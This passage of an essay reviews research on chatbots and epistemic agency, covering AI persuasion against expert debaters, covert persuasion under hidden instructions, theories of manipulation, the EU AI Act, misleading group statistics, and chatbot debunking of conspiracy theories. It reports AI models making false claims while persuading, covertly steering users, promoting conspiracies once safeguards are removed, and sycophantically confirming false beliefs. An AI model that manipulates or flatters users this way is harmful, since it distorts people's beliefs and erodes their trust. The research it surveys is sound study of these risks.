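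This doesn't prove that the falsehoods caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of producing so many claims. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against skilled people. The participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether they had a human partner. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the policies, done about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers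 came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Persuader | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The models may therefore have won because they could type much more than the champions, rather than because they argued better.

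Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

AI was also better than canvassers at raising donations. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

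Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after about four and a half months. People's opinions seem to return mostly to where they were after one conversation, but people who use chatbots every day may have many such conversations.

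### Eight weeks with a chatbot that has a hidden aim

The participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, but few people choose to discuss it with a chatbot. A chatbot's owner who wanted to influence users would therefore have to work a political message into conversations about other things. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this crudely in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball.

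Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built a chatbot and gave American voters a month to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

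The hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would have moved about 1% and 21% of votes, respectively. The 1% estimate could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6% to 3.7%.

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden group had seen the hidden message, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw the message, so it could not have influenced them. Those who did see it typically read about 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The hidden message would also have hurt the chatbot's owner, despite its small effect, because users in the hidden group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

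The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people in the hidden group had seen their last message weeks earlier. In the 2025 experiments on British opinion, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, it would be about 8 points after a month, still far more than 1.

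A less reassuring result came from the same study's first month, when the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly told it to take a positive view of social media with some participants and a balanced view with the rest. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the effect of the hidden messages on basic income, probably because everyone was discussing the subject at length. Hidden persuasion may therefore be weak mainly because the subject rarely comes up. Claire would raise the subject herself if she asked a chatbot whether her beliefs about race were true.

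### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A large effect doesn't by itself mean a loss of agency. If a friend gave Claire excellent evidence against racism and she changed her mind that afternoon, she would be exercising her epistemic agency. Whether a chatbot diminishes that agency depends on how it changes minds, and philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulation.

On a traditional view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. By that standard, the open conversations mostly seem not to be manipulative, since facts and evidence worked better than moral appeals. But people who respond to reasons should respond more to good ones, and true and false claims moved participants about equally. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely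 to include the argument that matters to a particular reader. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would be much closer to bypassing reason. The data don't show which explanation is right.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. By this test, the chatbot with secret instructions about basic income was manipulative and the open one wasn't, although the open one changed far more minds. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which people saw a pop-up warning that an advertisement was tailored to their personality. The tailoring still made the advertisements more persuasive. If influence is manipulative only when it is hidden, the warning ended the manipulation without removing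 this advantage.

Robert Noggle sees manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers a mistake. By this account, a campaigner who has a chatbot spread claims he knows to be false is manipulating people, but one who only tells it to be informative, and doesn't check what it says, may not be. A secret message about basic income might not count as manipulation if every claim in it were true, though Noggle could reply that the user has been tricked into thinking the chatbot is neutral.

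Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless. They want to influence someone and don't care whether their method helps that person see the reasons, but they needn't deceive or hide anything. One of the techniques in the 2025 experiments fits this account very well. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. The score didn't take truth into account. But a barrister, or a debater who wants to win £1,000, may not care much about truth either, so Klenk's test risks classing most professional advocates as manipulators.

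Secrecy and falsehood seem to matter most for the narrower question of Claire's control over her beliefs. If she knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side, she can give its arguments less weight and look for the other side's, as she could with a feed that she knew was filtering posts. She can't make that adjustment if the chatbot's instructions are secret. False claims are a problem even in an open argument, because she probably won't notice them. Like the filtered feed, they leave her able to reason but give whoever chose them a good deal of control over what she concludes. An open argument from accurate claims doesn't reduce her control in either way, even if it moves her by 21 points.

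The experimental results are less alarming than the headline figures in one respect, since the most clearly manipulative method, eight weeks of secret messages, did very little. But the open conversations that worked so well also contained many false claims, which is more alarming, and making the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. This isn't inevitable, since some of the newer models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. Accuracy depends on the people who build and instruct the chatbot, and users can't easily tell how careful those people were.

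### What the EU's ban covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones, which people can't consciously perceive. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company can break the rule even if it distorts people's behaviour unintentionally. The Act separately bans systems that do significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

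A company that copied the secret basic income chatbot would probably be using a manipulative technique, but a regulator would also have to prove that a shift of about 1 point had changed people's decisions and significantly harmed them, which would be difficult. The Act's preamble mentions harm to health and to financial interests, and it isn't clear that changing someone's vote would count.

The ban also concerns what people do, whereas epistemic agency concerns what they believe. If a chatbot secretly strengthened Claire's racism and she never acted on it, the ban wouldn't apply. It also doesn't cover ordinary lawful advertising or open persuasion that leaves people able to make an informed decision. The Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so their makers can sell them but must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

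Another EU law, on political advertising, addresses what Cambridge Analytica did more directly. Since October 2025, campaigns have needed people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online, and can't use sensitive data such as political opinions to profile them. These rules would have protected the 50 million Facebook friends, but they do less about persuasive chatbots, which hardly need personal data.

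## Group statistics presented without their causes

The third way in which Coeckelbergh thinks AI could hold Claire back is the defaulting of statistical knowledge. It involves a correlation between skin colour and success that may well be true. He thinks that easily found correlations "seduce" people away from the slower work of checking the evidence about causes. This concern is separate from propagandists' misuse of statistics, which long predates AI. Most people have no training in statistics and are especially vulnerable, because they are unlikely to know what a correlation leaves out.

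### Two true figures and a false conclusion

In a hypothetical society, two groups have 1,000 members each, and success depends only on family wealth. In both groups, 60% of people from wealthy families succeed, compared with 20% of everyone else. The first group has 700 members from wealthy families, and the second has 200.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy members who succeed | 420 of 700 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
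| Other members who succeed | 60 of 300 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All members who succeed | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

Suppose Claire belongs to the first group, sees only the bottom row, and concludes that her group is more able. Both figures are correct, but the 20-point gap disappears among people with the same family wealth. If 700 members of the second group had been born wealthy, 48% of that group would have succeeded too. Statisticians call this confounding. Wealth affects success and differs between the groups, so group membership seems to matter when it doesn't.

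She might also mistakenly assume that the averages describe everyone in each group. In her own group, 520 people fail, and in the other group, 280 succeed. If she picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 15% chance that the person from the other group succeeded and the person from her own failed.

Claire started with odds of 9 to 1 that her belief was true. She would expect a 20-point gap if her group were superior, but also if it were merely richer. Because the gap fits both explanations equally well, it should leave her odds at 9 to 1. If she never thinks of wealth, though, she will probably compare superiority with chance, and the gap will look like strong confirmation.

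Even the full table might not change her mind, because she could explain her group's larger number of wealthy families by saying that superior parents earn more. To rule that out, she would need some history. *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* (Sommet and Payne, 2025) cites research showing that Black poverty is higher today in American counties where more people were enslaved before the Civil War. This is another correlation, but a theory of racial superiority gives no reason to expect it. Coeckelbergh seems right that finding causes takes much more work than reading two percentages.

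### How people react to bare figures

Showing people a large racial disparity can make them less willing to support reform, though campaigners often assume the opposite. Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, showed 62 white voters at a Californian train station 80 mug shots of prison inmates. For some voters, 25% of the inmates shown were Black, and for others, 45% were. The experimenter then let them sign a real petition to soften the state's "three strikes" law, under which even a minor third felony could lead to a life sentence. Of those who had seen fewer Black inmates, 52% signed, compared with 27% of those who had seen more.

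A second experiment gave 164 White New Yorkers a written figure for the Black share of their state's prison population, either 40% or 60%. A third of those who read the lower figure said they would have signed a petition to end the city's stop-and-frisk policing, compared with 12% of those who read the higher one. The higher figure also made people more worried about crime, which partly explained the difference.

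The first result is fragile. The percentages correspond to 15 of 29 people and 9 of 33, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if 14 people had signed instead of 15. Nobody in either experiment got an explanation of the disparity, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. Hetey and Eberhardt also didn't ask people why they thought so many prisoners were Black.

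Later results have been inconsistent. *Structurally unjust* (2024) reports three studies in which white Americans saw similar figures and then rated their support for harsh sentencing:

| Participants | What the researchers compared | Support for harsh punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | Prisons 60% Black, or 40% Black | No detectable difference |
| 245 | Prisons 40% Black, or no racial figures | Higher with the figures |
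| 873 | Prisons 40% Black in a country 13% Black, or no racial figures | Lower with the figures |

The figures had no detectable effect on worry about crime in any of the three studies. The largest study found the opposite of what Hetey and Eberhardt had found. It was the only one to give the Black share of the whole population, which may have made the disparity look more like an injustice. But it also asked about a wider range of policies, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. Figures alone don't seem to have a dependable effect on which policies people support.

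People's existing explanations may matter more. In the study with 245 people, among those with egalitarian views who saw the figures, people who thought of racism as a matter of laws and institutions supported harsh sentencing less than people who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people interpret a disparity using whatever explanation they already have, such as the racist one Claire got from her upbringing.

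### The causes people supply themselves

Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, come closer to testing for Claire's mistake, because they asked people to explain the differences. In their first experiment, 329 people looked at a chart of restaurant workers' wages in four groups. Some saw a bar chart of the averages, while others saw a dot for every worker, which showed how much the groups overlapped. Neither chart included a reason for the differences. Participants then rated personal explanations, such as one group working harder, and external ones, such as its members working in more expensive restaurants.

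On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw the bars agreed with the personal explanations about 7 points more than people who saw the dots. Two further experiments, which showed the spread within groups in other ways, found differences of 5 to 7 points. These are small effects. Participants preferred external explanations, by about 16 points in the first experiment, though 38% of them agreed on average with the personal ones. So a chart without causes leads some people to infer that one group is better than another, but more often people infer external causes, for which the chart provides no evidence either.

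Half of the charts in the first experiment labelled the groups by race, and the rest used letters. People agreed less with both kinds of explanation when they saw racial labels. They may have realised that race was a poor basis for such conclusions, or they may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Holder and Xiong then dropped the racial labels, so their later results are less directly relevant to Claire.

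Sommet and Payne asked 1,036 white Americans to imagine visiting a place with many Black residents, who were either poor or typical of Black Americans. People who imagined poor residents agreed more that racial inequality there came from causes such as lack of effort, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, but also that it came from external causes such as unequal education, by 0.34 points. Imagining a poor neighbourhood is quite different from reading a percentage.

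Sommet and Payne also examined survey answers from 4,297 white Americans. Those in counties with more Black poverty were more likely to blame Black people's lack of motivation for racial inequality. They weren't more likely to blame a lack of inborn ability, an explanation that only 8% of the whole sample accepted. People misled by a bare statistic today may more often conclude that another group is lazy than that their own is naturally superior, though some may not admit the second belief to a survey interviewer.

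### Does it help to give the cause?

Hetey told Stanford News (2018) that "simply presenting the numbers is not enough", and she and Eberhardt recommended adding context that challenges stereotypes. Survey research gives this some support. Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2021), in *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, found that Americans' beliefs about the causes of racial gaps predict their support for policies to reduce those gaps better than anything else measured. Stantcheva (2021) wrote in a newspaper column that telling people how large the gaps are doesn't change how they explain them, and that many have settled on an explanation by adolescence. Explaining the causes can work better, but the beliefs that matter most for policy are also the hardest to change.

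This evidence is a problem for Coeckelbergh. If bare figures leave people's explanations as they were, Claire will keep her belief after seeing the statistic, as he predicts, but she would also have kept it without the statistic. The statistic reduces her control over the belief only if it makes her less likely to look for causes, and none of these experiments measured whether people went on to look.

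Group statistics can sometimes help even without an explanation of their causes. Spotlight on Poverty's *Deep racial inequality persists in the US* quotes researchers who found that data about the wealth gap between Black and white Americans did more than a story to make people acknowledge systemic white advantage. Holder and Xiong recount how a bar chart comparing promotion rates at NASA for white men and women of colour shocked the agency's leaders and made people ask why the rates differed, which helped Christine Darden, who worked on aerodynamics there, to advance.

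Causal explanations can also mislead. In an experiment with about 1,160 people, *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes* found that material about genetic differences slightly changed how far they attributed ethnic stereotypes to genes, but not how accurate they thought the stereotypes were. Coeckelbergh contrasts statistical knowledge with *scientific* knowledge of causes, but Claire's community presumably gave her plenty of false explanations for white people's success, and a white supremacist website will offer her another if she looks for a cause.

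### A system that uses statistics need not show any

The main objection to Coeckelbergh's third route is that he confuses how a system works with what it shows people. Machine learning works by finding correlations in data, whereas Claire reads a correlation and misinterprets it. Coeckelbergh connects the two by writing that AI offers people statistics "directly or in the form of categorization or recommendation". But someone who gets a recommendation doesn't usually learn the correlation behind it. A spam filter relies on correlations between certain words and junk mail, and people don't learn these by reading their inboxes. A feed might recommend a video to Claire because people who watched another video also watched that one, but she sees only the video itself, in which a historian could be explaining why white families are richer.

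One of Coeckelbergh's own examples illustrates well how a search engine can mislead someone, but it doesn't show statistical knowledge crowding out causal knowledge. He imagines searching for information about COVID-19 and getting conspiracy theories, because the algorithm has found that people who search for the topic tend to believe them. The algorithm uses a correlation, but the searcher gets a false causal explanation rather than a true statistic with no explanation.

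The gap between method and content is even clearer in chatbots, because an LLM learns statistical patterns in text, yet much of what it writes is about causes. If Claire gave a current chatbot the figures of 48% and 28% and asked whether they proved her group superior, it could explain confounding and work through the wealth example with her. This would take a minute and require no training in statistics. AI may have made correlations easier to find, but it has also made it easier to get help interpreting them.

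Coeckelbergh can answer by limiting his claim to statistical content. In the 2025 paper, he writes that Claire's statistics come from "content producers using AI and data science", whose work then spreads on social media. This narrower claim doesn't depend on how the feed works. Anyone with the data can now chart the difference between two groups in seconds, but finding out why they differ usually takes much longer. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions may also favour a striking chart over a careful explanation. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for how often people see group statistics online or how often an explanation comes with them.

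He could add that a chatbot's ability to explain confounding helps only people who ask, unless the chatbot brings it up unprompted. Someone who thinks the 48% and 28% figures need no explanation has no reason to ask about wealth. This seems to me the best part of the reply, because it applies even if Claire could get the explanation but is satisfied before she asks for it.

The mug-shot experiment suggests another reply, which Coeckelbergh doesn't make. Participants saw photographs of inmates and no statistics, yet those who saw more Black inmates estimated that the Black share of California's prisoners exceeded the white share by 36 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the others. The crime videos selected for Claire's feed could likewise lead her to associate race with crime. But the mix of videos depends on what holds people's attention, so the association might well be false,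 whereas Coeckelbergh assumes that Claire's correlation is true. If the association is false, a more representative selection of videos would help her at least as much as an explanation of causes.

### How to test the claim

The experiments on disparities used photographs, charts, written figures and imagined scenes that researchers had prepared, so they can't show whether AI makes a difference. In a better test, researchers would recruit people who want to reconsider a belief about why two groups differ, and first measure their knowledge of statistics. They would then randomly assign participants to see no figures, the two headline percentages, or the percentages broken down by wealth. Half the participants in each condition would get this material from a chatbot or feed, and half from an ordinary web page.

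The researchers would mainly measure whether people looked for a cause, for instance by asking a follow-up question or opening a link. They would then give everyone the same good evidence about wealth and measure how far people revised their beliefs. If Coeckelbergh is right, people who saw only the headline percentages should search less than people who saw no figures, and revise their beliefs less, especially if they know little about statistics. If they search more, as NASA's leaders apparently did, he is wrong about the effect of bare statistics. If they search less but the chatbot, the feed and the web page all have the same effect, the problem is with bare statistics in general, and AI matters only if it makes people see more of them. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to count separately how often real feeds, search results and chatbot answers present group differences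 without their causes.

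## Chatbots that correct a false belief and chatbots that confirm it

If Claire told a chatbot why she believed white people were superior, it could respond to her reasons, which a feed or a page of search results can't do. That might help her drop the belief or make her surer of it, and experiments have produced both results.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that evidence hardly affects belief in conspiracy theories, because the theories meet needs such as a sense of control or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory and accept it for different reasons, so a stock rebuttal doesn't address most of those reasons.

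The American participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. They then gave the model the participant's reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was wrong. The conversation lasted three rounds and took about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. A control group, 40% of the sample, talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats.

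Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study, and by 12.3 points more in a second. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and detected no rebound. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of the model's claims true and one misleading, out of 128 checked.

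Science published the paper, and in 2026 it warned readers about problems with the data. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still show a drop of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who worked on the Facebook study of like-minded sources, says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

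Later studies suggest that the facts account for most of the effect. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to people's values did no better than arguments tailored to their information, but both did better than simply telling people that the claim was wrong.

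### The nearest test of Claire's case

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment that comes close to Claire's case, though none has used a chatbot on a belief quite like hers. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Others discussed working from home, and a third group just read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

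The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points more than the bare label. Average confidence in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67, and was 70 about a month later. The control group's confidence also fell over that month, and the researchers estimate that about half the original effect remained. Most people probably still believed the theory, but less firmly.

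Prejudice was harder to change. The conversations had no detectable effect on how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. A month later, a direct comparison no longer showed a clear difference, though with so few people it could have missed one.

Claire might do better than these people, because she wants to change and they hadn't asked for help. But an antisemitic conspiracy theory makes claims about events, which facts can contradict directly. Claire already knows that no scientific evidence supports her belief, and part of that belief is a judgement about people's worth. A chatbot could rebut the pseudoscience and leave that judgement mostly intact.

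### The same method in reverse

The debunking chatbots argued for the accurate side because researchers told them to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also tried the opposite. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. The table gives changes in belief on the 100-point scale, along with the share of checkable claims that an AI fact-checker rated false when the model argued for the theory:

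| Version of GPT-4o | Argued against | Argued for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

Unless instructed to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. After the model's safeguards were removed, participants even rated its arguments as stronger when it supported the theory. But large changes in belief were more common after debunking in that experiment, with 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changing their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

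After the first experiment, the researchers reversed the damage by telling people that the model had misled them and having it rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

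Newer models may be harder to misuse this way. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that debunking conversations with chatbots also work on theories that are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested such conversations in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

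The accurate version of GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points, although 91% of the theories across the experiments were false. The few false claims it still made may explain some of this, but a selection of true claims can also mislead people.

### Chatbots that agree too easily

A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief without being told to, through *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. How often chatbots affirm false claims depends on the model and the test. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses.

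A chatbot that agrees with people can make them less willing to reconsider. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 1,604 people considered personal conflicts, either invented or from their own lives. Some got a response that endorsed what they had done, and others got a less agreeable one. The agreeable responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and thought it less biased, so they probably did not discount what it told them.

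Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite similar work by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. Accuracy fell in one analysis and showed no clear change in another.

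Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess a hidden rule that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people faced with this puzzle guess something like "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
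|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| The chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot did about as badly when it chose its own sequences as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became much less confident, as they should have. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because 11.8% of people found the rule with a version told to praise their thinking. A chatbot running a number game might reasonably treat a guess as a request for another example that fits it, so the result may not apply to conversations about race.

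### How a careful reasoner goes wrong

Even people who are neither biased nor gullible can be misled in this way. If a chatbot picks an example because it fits a person's guess, the example would have appeared whether or not the guess was right, so it is not evidence for the guess. But a person who thinks the chatbot picked the example at random will count it as evidence. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that such examples bring people no closer to the truth on average, but tend to make each person surer of their initial guess.

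Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate longer conversations. Their user updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. She starts out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion that reflects her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
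2. The chatbot finds two news items. Each has a 60% chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe and a 40% chance of suggesting danger.
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports her opinion, or makes one up.
4. She assumes a random pick and multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction the item suggests.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was.

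Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped but didn't solve the problem. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support her unless both items suggest safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She therefore reads about danger 64% of the time, instead of 40%. When she says vaccines are safe, she reads about danger only if both items suggest it, which happens 16% of the time. These figures imply that once she is more than about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she will on average see more items suggesting danger than safety, and drift further from the truth without reading anything false.

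Warning the user also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues compare the chatbot to a prosecutor who can influence a judge even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor orders a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent. The judge knows how the test works, but a flagged defendant is still 50% likely to be guilty, so he convicts 60 people. Without the test, he would have convicted nobody. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe during weeks of chatbot conversations that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was sycophantic, but his delusion continued.

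The simulation shows what could happen, but not how often it does. The simulated user also learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. If she read a newspaper too, she would see some items that the chatbot hadn't picked to please her.

### Convincing text and unchecked answers

In his 2025 paper on LLMs, Coeckelbergh argues that these systems produce convincing text without aiming at truth, even though their developers generally want the text to be true. A user may then adopt a false belief without checking it or considering whether to revise it later. She could check, but the technology encourages her to accept what she reads.

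The reversed experiments support part of this, since GPT-4o was just as persuasive when about a quarter of its claims were false. But adding one instruction cut that share to 6%, so developers can aim for accuracy.

The evidence on whether people accept chatbots' answers unchecked is mixed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong, and that tools for checking its answers made them more sceptical. But the conspiracy believers did not trust the chatbot blindly, since nearly three-quarters of those in the first study were still above the midpoint of the belief scale after eight minutes of mostly accurate counterarguments. People seem most likely to accept an answer unchecked when it suits them, which makes sycophancy a better example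 of Coeckelbergh's concern than invented facts.

He also warns of "epistemic incest", in which models learn from old text and from the output of earlier models. Their answers might stay true but become less relevant to the present, and miss feelings and experiences that people haven't written down. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to test this. It is probably less of a problem for recent events, because many chatbots now search the web, though AI also writes some of what they find. Searching helps less with knowledge that nobody has put into words.

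*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* coins the term "Epistemia" for fluent language taking the place of evaluation, and warns that chatbots make evaluation "optional". GPT-4o could not have followed the truth instruction so well without some way of telling true claims from false ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that language models can't test what they write.

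The conspiracy believers had to write down their evidence and respond to objections because the researchers designed the conversation that way. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question doesn't have to do either.

### Whose change of mind is it?

If a chatbot talks Claire out of her belief, she may have exercised her epistemic agency, or she may have come to depend on a machine instead of her community.

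The case for agency is that people seem to respond to the chatbot's arguments and not just to its authority. Answering people's evidence weakened their belief much more than telling them it was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The effect of a single conversation lasted for two months, and belief in other conspiracy theories also weakened slightly, as one would expect if people had thought about what they read. On Simion's account, a person who revises a belief this way is using her capacity to respond to evidence, even though the chatbot supplied the evidence.

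The case for dependence starts with the participant who went from 49% to 99% to 10%. Each change may have been reasonable given what the participant had just read, particularly the last, which came after the chatbot's lies were revealed. But the researchers determined the final figure by choosing which conversation came last. In the original experiment, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more.

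In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) thinks depending on a chatbot is a problem even when the chatbot is right. For Hila, a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer understands its basis, and coming from a reliable source is not enough. Reliable chatbots give people less reason to seek that understanding. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that AI help to find patterns and suggest hypotheses, while people keep control of judging them.

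Hila's standard is demanding. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer couldn't describe the studies, and it would be strange to say they don't know it. Claire will have to depend on someone for what she knows about genetics. It matters more whether she could notice her source's mistakes, which is easier if she understands some of the reasons and can compare other sources.

It is still unclear whether people retain the reasons, since the follow-up surveys mainly asked how confident they were. Researchers could ask participants some weeks later to explain why they had changed their minds, and then show them a new, misleading argument for the old belief. People who had understood and accepted the reasons should resist it better than people who remembered only the conclusion.

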